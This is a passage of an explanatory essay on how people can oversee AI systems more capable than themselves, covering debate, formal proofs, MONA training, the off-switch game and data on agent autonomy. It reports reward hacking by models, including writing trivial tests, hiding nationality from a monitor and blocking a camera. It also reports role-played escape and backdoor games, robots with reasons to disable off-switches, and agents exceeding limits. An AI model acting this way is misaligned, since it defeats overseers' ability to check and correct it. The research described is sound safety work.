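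The update is less solid than its size suggests. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. The finding about the better of the two comes from only 54 experiments. Results also varied greatly between experiments in both analyses, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. Still, the same pattern appeared with newer systems and different studies. The larger loss in 2026 isn't good evidence that the problem is getting worse, because the two confidence intervals overlap widely.

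The two analyses differ on what helps. In the 2024 analysis, showing people an explanation or the system's confidence made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. That gain was also larger when people and AI handled different parts of the task, and the combination then compared more favourably with whichever did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as ideas to test, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. If the finding about divided work holds up, an overseer would do better to take charge of particular kinds of decision, as Deep Blue's team did with draws, than to review every decision.

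### Managers who overrule a test

Companies have tried something closer to a real veto in hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work (*Discretion in Hiring*, 2018). Managers could overrule the test's recommendations, which might have been wise because a manager may notice something about an applicant that a test misses.

The firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so an earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring* could compare locations that had it with those that didn't yet. New workers stayed in their jobs about 15% longer at locations with the test. Managers who overruled it more often made worse hires on average than managers who faced similar applicants and overruled it less.

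These decisions had real consequences, unlike those in most of the laboratory experiments. A few of the exceptions may still have been good, even if many were bad, and a firm that banned them all would lose the good ones too. The 15% also measures only how long people stayed, so choosing a brilliant worker who left within a year would count against a manager, though the firm might be glad of the choice. The test was fairly simple, so its complexity can't explain the managers' poor results.

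### What became of human-computer chess teams?

Chess once seemed to show that a person could improve even a very strong machine. In 1998, Kasparov played the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, and each could consult a computer during play. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With the computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov wrote in The New York Review of Books that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

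In 2005, the website Playchess.com held a tournament that anyone could enter with any combination of people and computers. Teams of people and machines beat even the strongest computers playing alone. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs using three computers won the tournament, beating grandmasters who had better machines. Garry Kasparov credited their win to their skill at getting the computers to analyze positions very deeply.

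The amateurs contributed by deciding what the computers should examine, and they had analyses from three machines to compare. They could hardly have won by using their own chess judgment to veto moves. The tournament also took place when programs still had weaknesses that people understood. Kasparov thought that human strategic guidance and a computer's tactical accuracy complemented each other. In the inequality, *w* was still fairly high, and the players had a good idea of where the errors were.

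It is now much harder to argue that people and computers together play chess better than either alone, although as late as 2017 Campbell told Scientific American that this was "definitely true". Engines have improved greatly since 2005, and a person who overrules one on general principles is far more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. People may still add something in correspondence chess, where players can use engines and spend days on a move, but nearly all top-level games there end in draws, so any such contribution is hard to show. The teams of people and computers were successful, but people's judgement clearly improved on the best machines only while those machines had faults that people could find.

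### A veto against the wrong aim

All the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined score performance on tasks where the researchers know what a good result is. They test whether people can correct an AI system's mistakes, not whether people can stop a system that is working towards a different goal. A veto might be worth having to stop such a system even if it does harm when used to correct mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues make a related point about radiology and bail decisions, where a few rare errors can be extremely harmful. They say it may be right to involve people in these decisions even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided that people prevent some of those errors.

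In the example of 1,000 decisions, the overseer's veto adds about 31 errors. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the system has the wrong aim and would cause a disaster, and a 10% chance that her veto would then prevent it. The veto then has one chance in 1,000 of preventing a disaster, so it is worth having if the disaster would be at least as bad as about 31,000 ordinary errors. It is absurd to expect a disaster that bad from a system that books meeting rooms, but it may be realistic for one that runs a power grid. However, nobody has measured the 10% chance, and we can't get it from the experiments on hotel reviews and birds.

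The chance that an overseer catches a bad proposal could be lower when the system has the wrong aim than when it makes an honest mistake. How obvious an honest mistake is depends on the task, whereas a system with the wrong aim may choose its proposals with her reactions in mind. Suppose it has ten ways of getting what it wants, and she has an independent 50% chance of seeing through each. If it can predict which ones she would reject, it will fail to find an acceptable one only about once in 1,000 attempts. If it can't, it has to propose one without knowing whether she will reject it. She could then learn more about its aim from a single bad proposal that she catches and understands than from hundreds of good ones. Methods that help her judge proposals, such as having two AI systems argue in front of her, would improve her chances of catching a bad one.

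A wrong aim may also not be visible in any single decision. Suppose an AI purchasing agent slightly favours one supplier. Each order is defensible, because the price is only a little higher than elsewhere and the goods are fine. The overseer could approve every order for good reasons and still find at the end of the year that the company had come to depend on that supplier without ever deciding to.

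## Can a weaker judge be helped to evaluate a stronger system's decisions?

An overseer who vetoes decisions without help can easily make the results worse, because the system is better at the task than she is. She may do better with an easier task. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. Many of these methods rely on checking an answer often being easier than finding it.

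Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 works. The difference in effort grows with the size of the numbers. A laptop can multiply two primes of several hundred digits each almost instantly, but nobody knows how to recover them from their product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

For some tasks, checking an answer is as hard as finding it. A weak chess player may be able to check a forced checkmate in three moves, but a quiet move that pays off 30 moves later may be as hard for that player to check as to find.

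### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and assumptions by fixed rules, so a reader can trust the conclusion without following the proof.

A judge who can check a proof doesn't have to trust the system that wrote it. Unlike a good track record, a valid proof is just as reliable when it comes from a system with the wrong aim.

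In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had each been open for at least ten years. OpenAI explains in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the model produced the arguments, while staff helped to write them up and translate them into Lean. According to Quartz (2026), the Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that marks a step left unproved.

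On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, from a model it had not released. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid OpenAI service.

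Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others.

If an argument has no Lean version, mathematicians have to read it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Reviewing a major result usually takes months or even years, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In these cases, a few hours of computing can produce an argument that takes people far longer to check.

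Even a complete Lean proof doesn't show that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists correctly, but the formal requirement is only that the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The requirement omits the condition that the output must contain the same items as the input. Similarly, a theorem about all objects with two particular properties is trivially true if no object has both.

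Someone who knows the subject has to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. Lean also can't show whether a result is new or important, or explain why it is true. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that an independent group of mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted called publication the start of a process, because people still need time to understand the work.

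A business strategy has no comparable check. Suppose an AI system advises a company to sell a product at a loss for two years to drive a rival out of the market. Any proof that this will work would depend on assumptions about how customers and the rival will behave, and would be no better than those assumptions. Even if the company followed the advice for two years, it wouldn't know what would have happened otherwise.

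Some parts of the advice, such as the arithmetic, current prices and contract terms, are still easy to check. If the advice is wrong, the mistake may be in one of these parts, but the overseer may not know where to look.

### Letting two systems argue

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge weaker than either. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Each debater wins by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them herself.

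*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a company's software. One system writes the change and a second, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that a certain function returns a wrong value for a certain input, and the first system defends the function step by step. The critic then disputes one step, which uses a library of ready-made code, and claims that the library doesn't behave as the first system says. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

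A debate can quickly narrow a dispute to a single step that the judge can check by hand. Suppose a debater makes a false claim about the result of a computation with about a million steps. The debater must state what was in the computer's memory halfway through. At least one half of its account must then contain an error, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. They divide that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds only one step is left.

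The judge has checked one step in a million. She accepts the rest because the opponent chose not to attack it. That is a good reason only if the opponent was trying to win and could have found any error. If the opponent can always find errors, a dishonest debater should expect to lose, so honesty is the winning strategy. The 2018 proposal guaranteed this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider that assumption too strong.

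### A flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose two debaters argue about whether a huge number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know the answer.

The dishonest debater claims the number is prime anyway. It divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says none of them contains a factor. Its opponent knows this is false for at least one range, but would have to find a factor to know which. When the opponent picks a range, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten more, and so on. In this case the judge could run the quick test herself, but many questions have no such test.

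If one claim in ten is false in each of a debate's five rounds, an opponent that guesses will reach the error once in 100,000 debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that *obfuscated arguments* of this kind emerged naturally in earlier experiments.

One remedy is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. But this loses most of the benefit of debate, which is that nobody has to spell out the whole argument.

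Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead propose changing the opponent's job. One debater, the *prover*, divides its claim into smaller claims as before. The other, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover then chooses a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and divides that claim in turn. It gains or loses points depending on whether the estimator's next probabilities, or a human judgement in the last round, move in the direction it named.

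Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator says that exactly one is false, so the main claim fails, and gives each smaller claim a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the prover then picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the claim is true and the prover gains 0.1 points, and one time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. The prover therefore gains nothing on average, even though the estimator never identified the false claim.

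An honest prover does better because it knows which estimates are wrong. If the estimator gives a true claim only a 20% chance, the estimator must also underrate some of the smaller claims or contradict itself. The prover can follow the error down to a question a human can answer. Later rounds are worth more points, so the prover's gains there outweigh any earlier losses.

### The price of the remedy

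An honest prover may still lose if its argument depends on many claims all being true. Suppose a conclusion follows from 100 true claims. The estimator can treat exactly one of them as false and assign each a 99% chance of being true. It is then completely wrong about the conclusion, but the prover can't find any of the 100 claims on which it is wrong by more than one percentage point.

For this reason, the guarantee for honest provers covers only *stable* arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, when each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more robust argument. In the example of 100 claims, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, in a case where two thirds did. To overturn this majority, a critic would have to discredit a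 quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4.

With a ρ of 4 and five rounds, getting a useful training signal would take on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates, instead of the 100,000 needed if the opponent guesses among ten claims each round. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. That is safer than accepting false arguments, but it excludes long mathematical proofs, in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical claims and their own method for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

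The theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists but not how to train one. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so nobody can run it in practice. The bound on the estimator's computation also grows more than eightfold with each additional smaller claim, so the prover can offer only a few at a time. The method takes human answers to the smallest questions as correct, so the debate would not fix a mistake that people make consistently.

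An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this. The corrected theorem gives a reason to try the method, but experiments are needed to find out whether language models trained this way would become honest.

### Dishonest advisers at the chessboard

In *Deception Chess*, a small experiment on the forum LessWrong, a weak player called Alex took advice from three stronger players. Two of them wanted him to lose, and he didn't know which two. Alex played at very roughly 800 to 900 on the American rating scale, and his advisers at 1500 to 1600. His opponent was a chess program that the organiser put at 1200 to 1300.

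Alex won, but when the game ended he was 70% confident the honest adviser was Aphyer, who was one of the liars. He had concentrated on judging the moves rather than the people, and he found it much easier to evaluate a suggested move than to come up with one. His advisers suggested many moves he recognised as good but wouldn't have considered on his own.

Which adviser was honest also mattered little at one important moment. On move 21, the honest adviser recommended a queen move. Aphyer also thought it was the best move, so he made up a worry that the queen could get trapped, and Alex played something more cautious. A chess engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so Aphyer had accidentally saved Alex from what might have been a losing blunder.

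Alex also turned down good advice out of suspicion. On move 30, the honest adviser suggested pushing a pawn to reach a simpler, winning position. The move looked like a sacrifice, and everyone distrusted it, so Alex played something else.

The result is encouraging but weak evidence. The program played so badly that Aphyer, who had given mostly good advice in order to betray Alex later, never got the chance. A second game went worse. A beginner who was short of time captured a rook, although the honest adviser insisted that it was a horrible blunder, and he lost. The organiser never arranged a third game, and two games are too few to estimate a success rate.

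### How fast does oversight fail?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ran many more contests, with language models as both overseers and opponents. They called the model trying to evade oversight Houdini and the model trying to stop it the Guard. There were four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify and vote out a secret killer.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them.
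- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI system that wants to escape from its company, the Guard monitors it, and a third model decides what happens.

Each model received two Elo ratings for each game, one as Houdini and one as the Guard. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then estimated how often the Guard's side would succeed against a Houdini whose general rating was 400 points higher.

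| Game | Estimated success of oversight | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Helps Guards more than Houdinis |
| Debate | 51.7% | Helps Guards, hardly changes Houdinis |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Helps Houdinis more than Guards |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Helps Guards, hardly changes Houdinis |

Debate seems to do far better than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so at this gap debate helps the judge very little. More encouragingly, Engels and colleagues found that on three of their four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but not more misleading debaters. On the fourth, capability made little difference to judges or debaters.

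In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their hidden faults worked as intended. Their working faults were no harder for the Guard to detect than those of weaker Houdinis.

These percentages already allow for help from intermediate models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. More stages make the gap between one model and the next smaller, but every stage has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues chose the number of stages that gave the best chance of success.

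The percentages suggest that oversight becomes less likely to succeed as the gap grows, and that some tasks favour the overseer much more than others. But a human overseer can't use them to estimate her chance of success with a 2026 system, because they come from straight lines fitted to the ratings, and the models were only playing roles set by their instructions. Real debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge.

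### Should training reward steps or results?

A judge's opinion can also help train the system. In reinforcement learning, developers can reward a system for its final results or for individual steps that an overseer approves.

Rewarding results lets the system discover strategies that no person would have thought of, such as AlphaGo's 37th move. This is safe in Go, where winning is exactly what the developers want. In most other work, a system can also learn to raise its score in ways its developers would object to, which is called *reward hacking*.

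Giving a reward at every step doesn't prevent this if the system still tries to maximise the total. It may take one step only because that makes a later reward easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a programming task for a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model first wrote tests for a piece of software and was rewarded if the tests were correct. It then wrote the software and was rewarded if the software passed those tests.

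With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so its software could pass them by always giving that answer. Its measured reward was high, but the software did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. Each of the model's own tests was correct, so an overseer who checked them one by one would have found no errors.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action that maximises

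reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's opinion:

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The system optimises only the next step, so any long-term planning that the training rewards has to make sense to her. In the programming task, the model's first step no longer earned reward for making the second step easier. The model's measured reward was lower than with ordinary training, but the software it wrote was much better.

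Farquhar and colleagues tried two other tasks. In one, a model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to grant the loan. Nationality helped predict repayment, and a monitor looked for references to it. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass the information in hidden form. In the other task, a simple program moved blocks around a grid in view of a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to obstruct the camera so it could score twice. MONA prevented the reward hacking in all three tasks.

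Better foresight by the overseer led to better behaviour, but even noisy approval could work well. However, she has to give her approval without seeing how the action turned out, because reward hacking could return when approval depended on real outcomes.

### Good plans that the overseer can't recognise

Training with MONA gives a system no incentive to learn a plan whose merit its overseer doesn't see. Professional Go players at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, so training on their approval would not have taught AlphaGo to play it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation because an overseer who doesn't understand a plan can't tell whether it is brilliant or exploits a fault in the reward.

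The drawback is smaller than it may seem, because the overseer only has to recognise a good step, not think of it herself. If checking a step is easier than finding one, the system can still learn to do things she could not have done alone. She can also take her time during training. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval at that stage could draw on prediction markets or whole research projects, even if these would be far too slow while the system was in use.

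MONA doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step, for example by flattering her or by giving a persuasive explanation for a bad proposal. It also doesn't guarantee that the system has no hidden plan, since the system could have acquired one from other parts of its training.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of that time because those systems could do only limited harm. That judgement may no longer hold for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It is unclear how much MONA would reduce performance on long, realistic tasks, because both tasks for language models had only two steps.

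### Teaching the judge

Overseers can also try to understand what the system has learned. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became a superhuman chess player by playing against itself, without training on any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its network represented many of the concepts people use in chess.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't already have. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes how they did it:

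1. They searched the numbers inside AlphaZero's network for simple patterns that accompanied its plans, using its search through possible moves as well as the network.
2. They compared AlphaZero's games with human games, and kept only patterns that carried information missing from the human games.
3. They tested whether another AI program could learn each concept and use it to choose moves, and discarded the concepts that failed.
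4. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for people to solve.

Four top grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to solve puzzles unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions and tried again. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans.

In one position, most players would capture a pawn with the rook and continue attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the first rank to regroup its pieces on the queen's side, which it evaluated as the only way to keep its advantage. Without an explanation, an overseer might well reject this move as an aimless retreat.

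The results show that humans can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but not how much. Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that their test program couldn't learn, and their method finds only patterns with a simple mathematical form. The study tested four players and compared their scores before and after, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle.

The pupils were among the best chess players in the world, whereas an overseer may be far weaker than the experts in her field. The pupils still couldn't search through as many moves as AlphaZero, so they wouldn't always be able to tell whether a plan worked in a given position, even if they knew the idea behind it.

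The puzzles tested whether grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero, but an overseer also has to recognise when the system is wrong. A Go player who learned from KataGo how to judge surrounded groups of stones might learn to overlook the ring attack, as KataGo did.

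## What can people still control when they no longer approve each decision?

The passenger on the way to the airport can't judge his friend's turns, but he still chooses the destination. He can also give his friend only enough cash for one toll, ask to be consulted before any long detour, and tell his friend to pull over. An overseer who stops approving single decisions keeps similar powers. The table lists five ways a shop owner can control an AI agent that buys stock for her shop, without judging any particular order.

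| Control | Example for the shop | What the overseer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The aim | Keep popular goods in stock at the lowest yearly cost | What she wants, what she would refuse to sacrifice for it, and whether the agent is pursuing it |
| Resources and permissions | £5,000 a month and no access to the payroll | The worst the agent could do with what it has |
| Reversibility | Only orders that the shop can cancel within a week | Which actions people can undo, and whether she would notice a problem in time |
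| Stopping to ask | Before using any new supplier | Which situations matter, and enough to answer the question |
| Halting | Suspend all buying at any moment | That something is going wrong, and what a sudden stop would leave behind |

Such limits are easy to set badly. A cap of £500 per order doesn't limit the agent's total spending, because the agent could place 100 orders a day and spend £50,000. Permission to send emails might let it promise a supplier three years of business. So the overseer has to work out what the agent could do with all its permissions together, though she doesn't have to work out what it should do.

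Whether she can undo an action also depends on when she finds out about it. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days, they won't help with a file whose loss she discovers after 40. Still, the actions that nobody can undo may be few enough for a person to review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled about a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model, Claude, made the classification, and it saw each action separately.

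Halting an agent can do damage too. If an overseer stops it halfway through moving customer records to a new system, the old and new systems may each be left with only some of the records.

People can tighten or loosen these limits no matter how capable the agent is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has instead of treating it as an inevitable result of the agent's abilities. A spending cap protects even an overseer who is wrong about the agent's aim, provided the cap works without the agent's cooperation. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond the limits their developers had set.

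### Why would a system let anyone switch it off?

The power to halt a system is of little use if the system has a reason to stop people from using it. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and a system that is sure of its goal will usually expect to achieve less of it if someone switches it off. It can therefore have a reason to resist even without an instinct for survival.

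Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether this changes when a system is unsure what its goal is. In their game, a robot has a plan that is worth some amount *U* to a person. The robot's only goal is to benefit her, but it doesn't know *U*. It can do one of three things:

- carry out the plan at once, which gives her *U*;
- switch itself off, which gives her 0;
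- tell her the plan and wait, so that she can either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, and she knows whether the plan is good or bad, she allows it if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, which is 4 more than acting at once.

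With a person who never errs, the gain is always the smaller of two amounts:

P(*U* > 0) × (average benefit of a good plan) and P(*U* < 0) × (average harm of a bad plan)

Neither can be negative, so the robot never has a reason to bypass her. If it thinks the plan could be good or bad, it has a positive reason to wait, even if it is fairly confident the plan is good.

The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it can turn into a loss if the person makes mistakes. The table uses the same values of 10 and −20, for a person who makes the wrong choice equally often with good and bad plans.

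| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Gain if she never errs | Gain if she errs 5% of the time | Gain if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.00 | 3.40 | 2.80 |
| 95% | 1.00 | 0.48 | −0.05 |
| 98% | 0.40 | −0.11 | −0.62 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

A robot that is 80% confident does better to wait as long as she errs less than one time in three. At 98% confidence, she has to err less than about one time in 25. If she errs more often than these limits, a robot whose only goal is her benefit does better, by its own estimate, to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has good information about what it is supposed to do, the toddler would be a poor judge of any problem, and it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

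A person's errors matter less if she makes them mainly when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model her chance of allowing the plan as

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β = 5, she would allow the good plan 88% of the time and the bad one only about 2% of the time. The robot with 80% confidence would then gain about 3.0 by waiting.

They also derive a general formula for a robot whose uncertainty about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

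gain = σ² × *s* − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

Here *s* is the average rate at which her chance of allowing a plan rises with its value. If she pressed the switch at random, *s* would be zero and only the loss would remain, so the robot would have no reason to respect her choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the assumptions behind this formula typically unrealistic. Its own analysis covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

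This is awkward for an overseer whose system is better at the task than she is. As the system improves, it may become more confident while she finds its plans harder to judge. Both changes reduce its reason to wait for her.

However, the errors that matter in this game are about whether a plan is better than nothing. The shop's owner might be very bad at choosing among 1,000 suppliers and still know at once that she won't buy from one that uses forced labour. The system gains most from asking her when she knows something about her own wishes that it doesn't. But her answer is informative only if she understands what the plan would lead to. The game assumes that she does, whereas a real overseer may depend on the system to tell her.

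Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers can't solve the problem by making a system as unsure as possible. A robot that is too unsure can't tell which plan is worth proposing, and this reduces its usefulness more when it has more plans to choose from.

The game also covers a single decision in which the person is the robot's only source of information. If there were another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. The robot's reasons to wait all come from its goal of benefiting her, so a system with some other aim would have no such reason, however unsure it was about what she wanted.

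### Should a system follow a mistaken order?

A self-driving car should give up the wheel when its owner takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches to manual driving by accident. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses these cases to introduce a model in which a person repeatedly gives a robot orders. She knows what she wants but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot doesn't know what she wants, but it can learn from her orders.

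A robot that always obeys a person is only as good as her orders. A robot could instead infer what she probably wants from all her orders so far, then do whatever serves that best. Milli and colleagues prove that, if the robot's model of her is accurate, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better unless she always gives the best order. To do better, it must sometimes disobey her, and as it learns, it ends up obeying only when her order is the best one.

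The less reliable a person's orders are, the more a robot can eventually gain by disobeying them. But unreliable orders are also poorer evidence of what she wants, so the robot takes longer to learn it.

The proof depends on the agent knowing what kinds of things its owner might care about. Suppose a shop owner cares about price, speed of delivery and buying from local firms, but her agent considers only price and speed. She orders from a local bakery that is more expensive and slower than others. No sensible weighting of price and speed would explain this, so the agent treats the order as a mistake and buys elsewhere. It will keep overruling orders like this, even though she is right about what she wants.

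In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots that ignored some of what the person cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant things as well as what the person cared about obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than robots that simply obeyed. A designer who isn't sure what people care about should therefore have the robot consider too many things rather than too few.

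Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to detect that it is missing something. The robot obeys for a trial period (ten orders in their simulations) and checks, for each order, whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were the only one it had seen. A robot that isn't missing anything will pass for nearly any order, because there is no other evidence for the order to contradict. A robot that often fails the check should go on obeying. In the simulations, the check improved the results of robots that were missing something and did no harm to the others.

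They advise aiming in the long run for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, and in the meantime making sure that design mistakes lead to too much obedience rather than too little. That seems right for present systems, whose developers can't list everything their users care about. Obedience has drawbacks, but designers can at least predict them, since an obedient system does no worse than the orders it receives. A system that confidently overrules people because it misunderstands them has no comparable limit on the harm it can do.

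### From approving actions to watching for trouble

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, people did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. A *turn* lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

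Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and it advises governments against requiring people to approve every action. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

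The company names several reasons for caution. Its default settings push beginners towards approving each action. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Software is unusually easy to test and review before anyone uses it, so people may be slower to give up approvals in law, medicine or finance. The people who reach 750 sessions probably aren't typical of everyone who started, since those who disliked the agent are likely to have left.

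On a less favourable reading, the interruptions show that people were present, but not that they caught the agent's errors. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says of the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic's list of reasons for interrupting partly supports this reading. In 32% of cases, people wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%).

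Suppose a user interrupts an agent in 9% of its turns, and 32% of those interruptions correct a mistake. If the agent makes a mistake in 20% of its turns, she catches about 14% of the mistakes while it is working, though she could still find the rest afterwards. The 20% is invented because Anthropic doesn't report how many errors people missed. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether experienced users oversee the agent better or just differently.

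Agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models showed a similar pattern. Claude found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine). One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, but Anthropic also can't see whether customers review the work later.

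Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Claude resembles the robot that waits when it is unsure, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments and may ask needless questions. An overseer who relies on an agent to stop and ask needs to know how often it fails to stop when it should.

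### Who decides what to build?

People who stop approving actions may still set the agent's goals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each session. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions on how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change.

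The model also rated how well each person seemed to understand the task. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert by this measure if they tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. Claude typically took 12 actions after an expert's instruction before receiving the next one, compared with about five after a novice's.

Experts got better results as well. A session counted as a verified success if the person seemed to have achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and people at intermediate level or above in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Knowing how to program mattered much less. People in software occupations had verified successes in about 30% of their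 sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other occupations.

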